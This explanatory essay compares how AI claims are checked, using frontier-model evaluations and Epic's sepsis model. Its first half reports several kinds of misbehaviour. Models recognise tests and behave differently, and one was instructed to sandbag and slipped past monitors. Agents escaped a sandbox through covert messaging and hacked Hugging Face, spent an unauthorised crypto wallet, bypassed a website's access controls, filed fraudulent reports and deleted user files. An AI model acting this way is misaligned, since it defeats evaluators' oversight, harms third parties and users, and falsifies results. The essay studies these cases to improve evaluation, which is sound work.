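Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Sometimes the model writes in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial. At other times the only sign is in its internal activity, which researchers can partly interpret.

The problem was already serious enough in October 2025 that Anthropic withheld results. Its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 included far-fetched scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic explained in the system card that the model had often remarked on being tested, and that the company didn't trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

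In 2026 Anthropic began to publish measurements of how often models recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when Anthropic examined the model in April, it found signs in about 29% of test transcripts that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Recognition was visible only in the model's internal activity in 6.5% of individual conversation turns and only in its words in 0.8%, so a tester who could read only the words would have missed most of it. The clear cases came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from ones that hinted at a test.

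In November, Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2, so the results can't be compared with April's 29%. A second model read the evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2, the newest of four models given the same kind of assessment, scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

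In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't say how, or how much, evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. The other results would still be a fair guide if the model only phrased its replies more carefully in those 43% of transcripts, but not if it decided against deceiving anyone because it suspected a test.

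In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another contributor, peralice (2026), tried to measure the effect from outside. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when put in a situation that tempted it to. Adding a sentence that told the model it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

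This work took a couple of days and used one artificial situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test also differs from the model working it out itself, and the model may have taken the sentence as a hint to behave. But if the result holds up, someone who gave Fable 5.2 an obvious test could report about a fifth of the cheating rate they would find with a less obvious one.

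A model could also behave worse when it takes a situation to be a test. If it mistakes a real situation for a simulation, it might take risks that it would avoid if it recognised that real people were involved. So we can't correct a score just by assuming that the model behaved better in the test than it would in real use.

A model could in principle also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and found that its monitors failed to catch it. That shows Astra can sandbag unnoticed, but not that it does so without being told to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. For now, the better-documented reason to distrust a low score on dangerous abilities is weak elicitation, meaning that testers failed to draw out all the model can do. Models recognising that they are being tested is a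 bigger problem for tests of how they behave.

### Why a second tester doesn't solve it

An outside evaluator gains nothing from a low score, so independence helps with weak elicitation, but the model can still recognise the test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research tested it and found no serious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

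A short calculation shows how much evidence can disappear. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share r of the tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour at the rate

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises no tests, 1,000 runs will almost certainly reveal the problem, with about ten cases. If it recognises 95% of tests, the observed rate is 0.05%, and there is a 61% chance that 1,000 runs will reveal nothing. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs would usually suggest a misbehaviour rate below 0.3%. When the model recognises 95% of tests, the same result is compatible with a rate of up to 6% in runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

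The 95% is an invented figure, and Anthropic's measurements are much lower on average. But that average covers thousands of varied scenarios, and recognition seems to be most common in the extreme ones, which matter most for catastrophic risks. If a second evaluator writes similar scenarios, the model will probably recognise those too, so a second clean report may add little evidence. The Michigan team didn't have this problem, because each new hospital's patients gave fresh evidence about the sepsis model.

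A good result is ambiguous if the model may have recognised the test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because the model cheated so openly that OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. METR had also seen it reason about the test environment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and METR says no ordinary test before release could settle whether it had. OpenAI faces this difficulty with Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because of evaluation awareness.

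Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' internal workings. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* adds that they currently lack both the time and the access to test for the problem rigorously. It also recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. Deeper access would let outsiders detect some cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, but it wouldn't remove all doubt. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, and its August risk report still lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

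The direction of the developer's interest and the error to look for depend on the claim:

| Claim | Where the developer's interest pushes the number | Error to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A medical warning model is accurate | Up | An easy definition of the illness, or scores from after doctors had acted |
| A model is good at programming or mathematics | Up | Questions in the training data, the best of many versions, or a set-up that customers don't get |
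| A model can't help make biological weapons | Down | Refusals counted as inability, too few attempts, or no threshold fixed in advance |
| A model isn't dangerously good at hacking | Down to avoid safeguards, up to sell security products | Single attempts, poor tools, or an unexplained rule for counting cheating |
| AI isn't yet greatly speeding up the company's own research | Down to stay under a threshold, up to impress investors | A vague limit in place of an estimate, or a threshold that has moved |
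| A model rarely deceives or cheats | Down | Tests that the model recognised, or too few realistic ones |
| Safeguards stop misuse | Up | Weak attackers, or attacks like those used in training |

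## Can the claim be checked against what happens in the world?

The Michigan researchers checked Epic's claim against what happened to patients. They used records of 38,455 completed hospital stays, which were detailed enough to determine which 2,552 had involved sepsis. Nobody keeps comparable records for a frontier model. The nearest equivalents are logs of real conversations, experiments in which people attempt a job with and without AI, and incident reports.

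This evidence can bear on three different questions:

| Level | Question | Sepsis model | Frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Does the system get the right answer on a test? | AUROC, sensitivity | Benchmark score, rate of misbehaviour in tests |
| Usefulness | Do people work better or faster with it? | Time until patients get antibiotics | Time to finish a program, steps completed in a laboratory |
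| Outcomes | Is anyone better or worse off? | Deaths, days in hospital | Working software, successful attacks, people harmed |

Epic's AUROC was a claim about accuracy, as are most figures in a system card. A system can have poor accuracy and still help people, as version 1 of the ESM may have.

### A randomised study of Epic's alerts

The best evidence that the model helped comes from MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that treats many poor and uninsured patients. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised study in MetroHealth's main emergency department between August and December 2019. Epic publicised this study in September 2021, shortly after the Michigan paper.

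The hospital had first run the model silently for nine months. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that an alert at a score of 5 caught 89.5% of the patients with a suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care. By that standard, 27% of alerts were correct, and 53.6% came before the patient had received antibiotics.

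The study assigned patients to one of two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. The model scored patients in both groups. When a patient in one group reached the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's electronic board and a pharmacist got a notification. In the other group, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. Alerts were visible for 285 patients and hidden for 313.

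| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 3.2 days | 4.0 days | 0.12 |
| Died in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |
| Came back to hospital within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

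A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alert had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With the alert, patients got antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, and the combined measure of survival and time at home improved by a day and a half. The other four results also favored the alert, but chance could explain any one of them. Only 48 patients died within 28 days, so the results are compatible with anything from about eight fewer deaths per hundred patients to slightly more. Staff didn't give antibiotics to more people, although one worry had been that they would.

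Faster antibiotics probably didn't save many of these lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay. If that is a relative increase, cutting the delay by 42 minutes would lower a death rate of 9.9% to about 9.6%, but the rate was 6.0% in the group with visible alerts. The rest of the difference must come from chance or from something else the alert set off, such as a doctor arriving sooner. In Tarabichi's data, a patient's wait for antibiotics was also only weakly correlated (−0.18) with days alive and out of hospital.

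The design has weaknesses too. Staff could see which patients had flags, and the same staff treated both groups. The hospital also ended the study early. Tarabichi wrote in AJMC, a managed care journal, that after five months it would have been unethical to withhold the alert from half the patients. The decision is understandable, but stopping a trial when the results look good tends to exaggerate them, because they are partly luck that would have evened out with more patients.

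### How a model with a poor AUROC can help

Tarabichi gives several reasons why his results look so different from Michigan's. MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department, where a larger share of alerts were correct. It judged the model by deaths and long stays in intensive care rather than by a definition of sepsis. It also compared staff who had the alert with staff who didn't, whereas a validation study tests a model "in a vacuum", as he put it in AJMC.

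His last reason matters most. A reminder can help even if it tells the doctor nothing new, which an early warning can't do. Hospitals also lose time after a doctor suspects sepsis, while someone enters the order, the pharmacy prepares the drug and a nurse gives it. At MetroHealth, the median time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4, a step that depends little on how well the model predicts sepsis. A model that reacts to doctors' orders is nearly useless as an early warning, but it could still alert a pharmacist at the right moment that a patient needs antibiotics soon.

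The alert also seems to have sped up decisions. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6. Among the 341 patients whose alert apparently came before any antibiotics, the wait from arrival fell from 3.6 hours to 2.7.

The study can't show how much of its result depended on Epic's model. It had no group of patients for whom a simpler rule, such as a count of abnormal vital signs, notified a pharmacist, and such a rule might have worked as well. The study also doesn't support the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, because it didn't measure AUROC. A hospital that installed the alert on its general wards without the pharmacists would be using it in a way that MetroHealth hadn't tested.

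### What Epic said about outcomes

Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Healthcare IT News in 2021 that MetroHealth's patients got antibiotics "almost an hour faster", had shorter stays and lived longer. "Almost an hour" is a generous description of 42 minutes, and the study didn't separately establish that stays were shorter or that patients lived longer. Vendors aren't alone in this kind of exaggeration. Case Western Reserve University, where Tarabichi teaches, also announced that the system improved survival rates.

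Barey added that other customers had reported that sepsis mortality fell by 20.6% and patients received antibiotics 21% faster. She gave no comparison group for either figure. Tarabichi's slides, which aren't specifically about Epic's figures, explain why a comparison group matters. Most studies of sepsis alerts compare a hospital before and after it installs one, and staff tend to do better when they know they are being watched. Recorded sepsis mortality also tends to fall over time even without an alert, partly because hospitals diagnose more mild cases.

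That last effect alone can produce a figure like Epic's. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis a year and 20 of them die. After it installs an alert, doctors diagnose 25 more patients a year, with illness so mild that all of them would have recovered untreated. The alert saves no one, so 20 patients still die, but out of 125 instead of 100. Mortality falls from 20% to 16%, which the hospital can truthfully report as a 20% reduction.

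Barey also cited UCHealth in Colorado, where Epic's model produced 19% fewer alerts than an older warning score. Nurses welcome fewer alerts, but the figure doesn't measure whether patients did better. Whether sepsis alerts in general help patients is still an open question. According to the registration on Veeva's trial site for SEPTIC, a trial of pop-up alerts based on older criteria, it is unknown whether such tools improve care.

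### Novices in a laboratory

Frontier models have shown the opposite mismatch in biology, with high test scores but little measured benefit. By 2025 they were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and developers had begun to warn that the models might help amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM assistance improved novices' performance in a real laboratory.

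The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried to teach themselves techniques for producing a virus, working with one that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

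Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

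Too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial bears directly on some of the developers' 2025 claims. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats, and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the model might be dangerous. Participants could use both OpenAI's o3 and Opus 4, without the usual safety filters. The results fit OpenAI's description, and they don't show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful, since a 1.4-fold increase would matter if many people tried. They have no bearing on whether a model could replace a rare expert, which is Anthropic's higher threshold.

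Every model in the trial was also at least 15 months old by December 2026. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Expected and measured benefits

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gathers cases in which AI delivered less than people had expected. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, for which Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan found 0.63. Another is a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

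This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much AI speeds up their work, including AI companies' surveys of their own staff. It is much weaker evidence of what AI does for programmers today, because the tools dated from early 2025 and METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results varied even among older tools. In another trial that Lobentanzer cites, programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a small self-contained exercise 56% faster, a bigger gain than they had thought.

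The medical examples are AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft publicised an average saving of five minutes per consultation for its scribe, DAX. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX cut the time spent on notes by 1.7%, which was indistinguishable from zero, while a competing product cut it by 9.5%. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering the product, which is smaller than the effect it can have for a doctor who always uses it.

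Some of these gaps are partly due to comparing different things. Microsoft's five minutes covered the whole consultation, while the trial timed only the notes. For Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, Lobentanzer compares 96% agreement with specialists on lung cancer with 48.9% on colon cancer. The review also treats the sepsis model purely as a failure of accuracy and leaves out the MetroHealth study. It makes a sound case for measuring usefulness separately, but Lobentanzer picked the examples, so they can't be used to estimate how much developers exaggerate on average.

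### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Researchers can check a claim about how often a model misbehaves against logs of what the model did after release, much as they can check a sepsis prediction against a patient's chart. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response from each and had the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counted how many of the new responses deceived the user, broke content rules or misbehaved in some other way. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compared the two rates.

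The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, and because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, a forecast can be off by a factor of two to five without lowering the correlation much.

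For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well as the simulation. That assumption gave a closer figure for nine of the 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage for their own method. The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It predicted the correct direction for 84% of increases or decreases by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses but which occurred in 35.2.

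OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a 21-fold error in its own forecast. Epic's customers never saw a comparable figure for the sepsis model. But an automated grader based on GPT-5 decided what counted as misbehaviour both before and after release, so both of OpenAI's figures omit any misbehaviour the grader can't recognise, much as Epic's omitted sepsis that nobody had billed for. The data also excluded business customers and programming agents, whose mistakes can do the most damage.

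The check isn't yet routine either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company couldn't fairly test its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much in between. Outsiders can try making similar forecasts. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But an outsider would still need OpenAI's logs to find out whether those forecasts came true.

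### Harms too rare to see in testing

Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, often enough for the Michigan team to count cases. If it had occurred in one stay in 100,000, the team would have had a 68% chance of finding no cases among 38,455 stays. Many of the harms people fear from frontier models are at least that rare.

By the rule of three, n clean runs still leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n, so after 300 of them the true rate could be 1%. Suppose that a popular model handles 100 million requests a day:

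| Clean test runs | Failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The third row is about the limit of OpenAI's simulation, since Williams and colleagues estimate that the rarest new misbehaviour they could expect to detect would occur in roughly 0.003% of responses. No developer could feasibly run the tests in the last row before each release.

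The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs of the same ten scenarios mostly show how the system performs on those ten. The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which stopped being true at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### What had been claimed before the Hugging Face incident

In its system card for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI said that in testing the models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. It acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had asked for, but described the absolute rates as low. It also said it had never seen Sol take a harmful action as part of a broader plan.

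Two days later, OpenAI's agents were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline had found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software store, and then a way onto the internet. They went looking for answers to the test and gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems by exploiting previously unknown flaws in its software and using passwords that people had left exposed online. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

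Read literally, most of the system card is still accurate. It didn't cover the research model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. Sol agents played a smaller part, repeating one of the break-ins and copying some private test data to a public page. The tests had also left out the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

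But a reader of the card would have misjudged what OpenAI's agents could do that week. The card described products at release, and the danger arose earlier, while the company was training and testing other models. It also arose from thousands of agents working together. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Once one agent had found a flaw, the others could use it, so a single agent's low success rate was a poor guide to what the group could do.

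OpenAI also had relevant evidence before it published the card. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use, but the monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, weren't running on the hacking tests. OpenAI believes the current version of its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

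### OpenAI's other published cases

In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of other misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had often taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

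On 26 June, during a test task, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent some of the money. OpenAI discovered this in September, so when it called the rate of such behaviour low in its July system card, it was counting only the cases it had caught by then. The rate may have been low, since one more case hardly changes a figure per 100,000, but nobody yet knew how many cases were missing.

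Another case raises doubts about the automated graders that such counts depend on. An unreleased model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The grader for that task marked some of the resulting responses as correct. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

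Events have also borne out some of the unflattering results OpenAI published about its own product. The system card described Sol running a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that a user hadn't named, which may have destroyed some of the user's work. It also gave Sol a slightly worse score than GPT-5.5 for not overwriting users' data. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated three days after the card and records complaints from users that Sol had deleted their files and databases.

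Outsiders can sometimes find an incident without the developer's help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, and OpenAI then admitted that it had known of the episode and not disclosed it. Like the patients' charts in Michigan, the edit history provided independent evidence because it existed for other reasons and OpenAI didn't control it. An agent that misbehaves entirely inside a company's network leaves no such record for outsiders.

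The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers. Neither that count nor OpenAI's 19 can be turned into a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents did in total. The counts can't be used to rank companies either, because a company that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will seem worse than one that does neither. Incidents can still disprove a claim that something doesn't happen and show testers where to look next.

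### How long a check takes

MetroHealth was already running Epic's model silently in 2018, about three years before the first independent test appeared. By then more than 100 institutions were using it, and Tarabichi, citing that figure in his slides, asks, "but where was the data?" His own study took about two years to prepare and carry out, and its results came out more than a year and a half after the last patient. The evidence kept most of its value despite the delay, because version 1 had fixed weights and many hospitals kept it for years, so a result from 2021 still described the product they were using in 2025.

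Evidence about frontier models goes out of date much faster. OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, then GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra by September, or roughly one model every two months. The novice biology trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, enough time for about four releases at that pace.

Investigations of incidents can be quicker. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. They published their findings on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Comparing forecasts with conversation logs could be faster still, since the grading is automated, as long as the developer keeps its method stable between releases.

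An alarming result stays relevant to later models longer than a reassuring one. If a trial had found that the models of mid-2025 greatly helped novices make viruses, people would have good reason to worry about every more capable model since, unless its safeguards were better. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result applies only to the models they tested, and extending it to any later model would require repeating the trial.

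## What do disclosure rules, local testing and mandatory audits add?

Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022, and when researchers at four health systems tested the new version, their figures roughly matched Epic's. No law required Epic to revise the model or anyone to test it. American regulators later required developers of such software to describe how they had validated it, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Several governments are now arranging outside audits of frontier models, but most of these audits haven't started.

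### What Epic changed

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it to customers in August 2022 (November, by other accounts). Version 1 added up weighted facts from the patient's record. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can detect combinations such as a fast heartbeat in a patient whose blood pressure is falling. It also relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic encourages hospitals to train it further on their own patients' records.

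Epic also stopped using hospital billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition. It requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Researchers who apply it to hospital records look for a culture order, at least two doses of antibiotics and, at around the same time, a two-point rise on a standard scale of organ failure.

Epic told Becker's that the Sepsis-3 definition didn't exist when the company developed its first model. That is plausible, because the development data ran from 2013 to 2015 and the definition came out in 2016. But Epic didn't release version 1 until 2018, so it had time to test the model against Sepsis-3 first.

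### Four health systems test version 2

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The team included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the 2021 study that criticised the model, and Yasir Tarabichi, who had led the favourable trial at MetroHealth. Every hospital had fine-tuned the model before the test. The researchers set each hospital's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

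| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC per hospitalisation | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per hospitalisation | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
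| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Outside tests found an AUROC 0.01 below that range at Michigan and 0.06 above it at MetroHealth, so these results give no sign that Epic exaggerated. However, readers can't look up how Epic got its range, because Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source.

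The alerts are still a burden, since staff would have to deal with or mute 21 to 35 of them for each patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Muting a patient's alerts for eight hours reduced the total but didn't make the remaining alerts much more accurate.

The last row of the table concerns patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. If we count those patients as misses, the model caught between 42% (Michigan) and 54% (Emory) of all cases, not 60%. No model could have given much warning of sepsis that was present almost on arrival, but hospitals should know that the 60% excludes these cases.

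### Did the critics improve the product?

Epic began work on the upgrade in February 2021, so a paper published that June can't have prompted it, although the Colorado study had already reported an AUROC below Epic's range in 2019. Critics complained that the model used antibiotic orders, was trained on billing data and didn't suit every hospital, and Epic changed all three. Epic had 14 months after the paper to respond before the release, and the criticism probably made some difference. Epic told Becker's only that it had made the upgrade to improve the software.

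The definition of sepsis changed along with the model, so comparing the old AUROC of 0.63 with the new 0.82 to 0.92 wouldn't show that the model got better. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by running version 1 silently on the same patients and judging both versions by Sepsis-3. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. At the same 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, about half that of version 2.

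Version 2 is better, but the comparison favours it. Epic designed it around Sepsis-3, and each hospital had tuned it to local patients, whereas Epic had trained version 1 to predict billed sepsis and kept its weights fixed. Nobody has published a comparison without the fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from Epic's new design and how much from the hospitals' own data. Version 1 could also look mediocre or good depending on where and how researchers tested it. At one site it reached 0.84, slightly above the range Epic had originally claimed.

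The new definition only partly answers Singh's complaint that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they require a culture and antibiotics, so they still count a patient whose sepsis nobody ever treated as not having had it. But among the cases it caught, Version 2 typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital.

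Many patients haven't benefited from the improvement. By Epic's count, version 2 had reached 731 hospitals by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Is a sepsis alert a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Broadly, the exclusion covers software that gives clinicians information and options but doesn't tell them what to do.

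The FDA's 2022 guidance added a condition that software excluded from device regulation must not be intended for time-critical decisions, which would seem to rule out excluding a sepsis alert. The agency removed that condition in January 2026. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that clinicians can now use software in more ways without it becoming a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* disagrees, because several examples in the new guidance still treat time-critical software as a device. The training provider CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among those examples, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

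Under the rules as written, a sepsis alert probably still counts as a device, but device law was never going to require checks of most of the numbers that Epic publishes. Epic's model for predicting missed appointments, whose published AUROC was 15 points higher than outsiders found, doesn't give medical advice. A model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the coming year may also fall outside device law, because it isn't obviously time-critical.

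### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Developers don't have to seek certification, but more than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. In late 2023 ONC added a transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records to this programme. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls it the first such federal requirement.

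The rule, known as HTI-1, required developers to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, uses it doesn't suit, and descriptions of its training and testing data. Developers also had to explain how they validated the tool, report how well it performed, and manage its risks. In a 2026 letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

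A new rule, HTI-5, abolishes both the label and the duty to manage risks. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its main effective date as 28 December, so developers still had to provide the label in early December. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. ONC eventually removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it kept its plan to abolish the label.

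Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, though the label accounts for only part of that.

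Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because a nurse on a night shift has no time to study validation methods but a hospital's purchasing or safety committee does. This seems right, since the label can be useful to those committees even if nurses don't read it.

### What a label does if nobody repeats the test

If Epic had released version 1 with this label, filled in honestly, hospitals would have learned how old and limited the development data were, and probably that "sepsis" meant sepsis that a hospital had billed for. A careful committee could have seen from this alone that the accuracy figure might not apply to patients whose sepsis the staff had missed.

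Epic couldn't have told the committee that the AUROC would be 0.63 at Michigan, because it didn't know. Disclosure shows when a test was badly chosen, but it doesn't correct a figure that turns out differently elsewhere. It also makes later checks possible. Patel and colleagues could compare Epic's figures for six of its tools with outside results only because Epic had published them.

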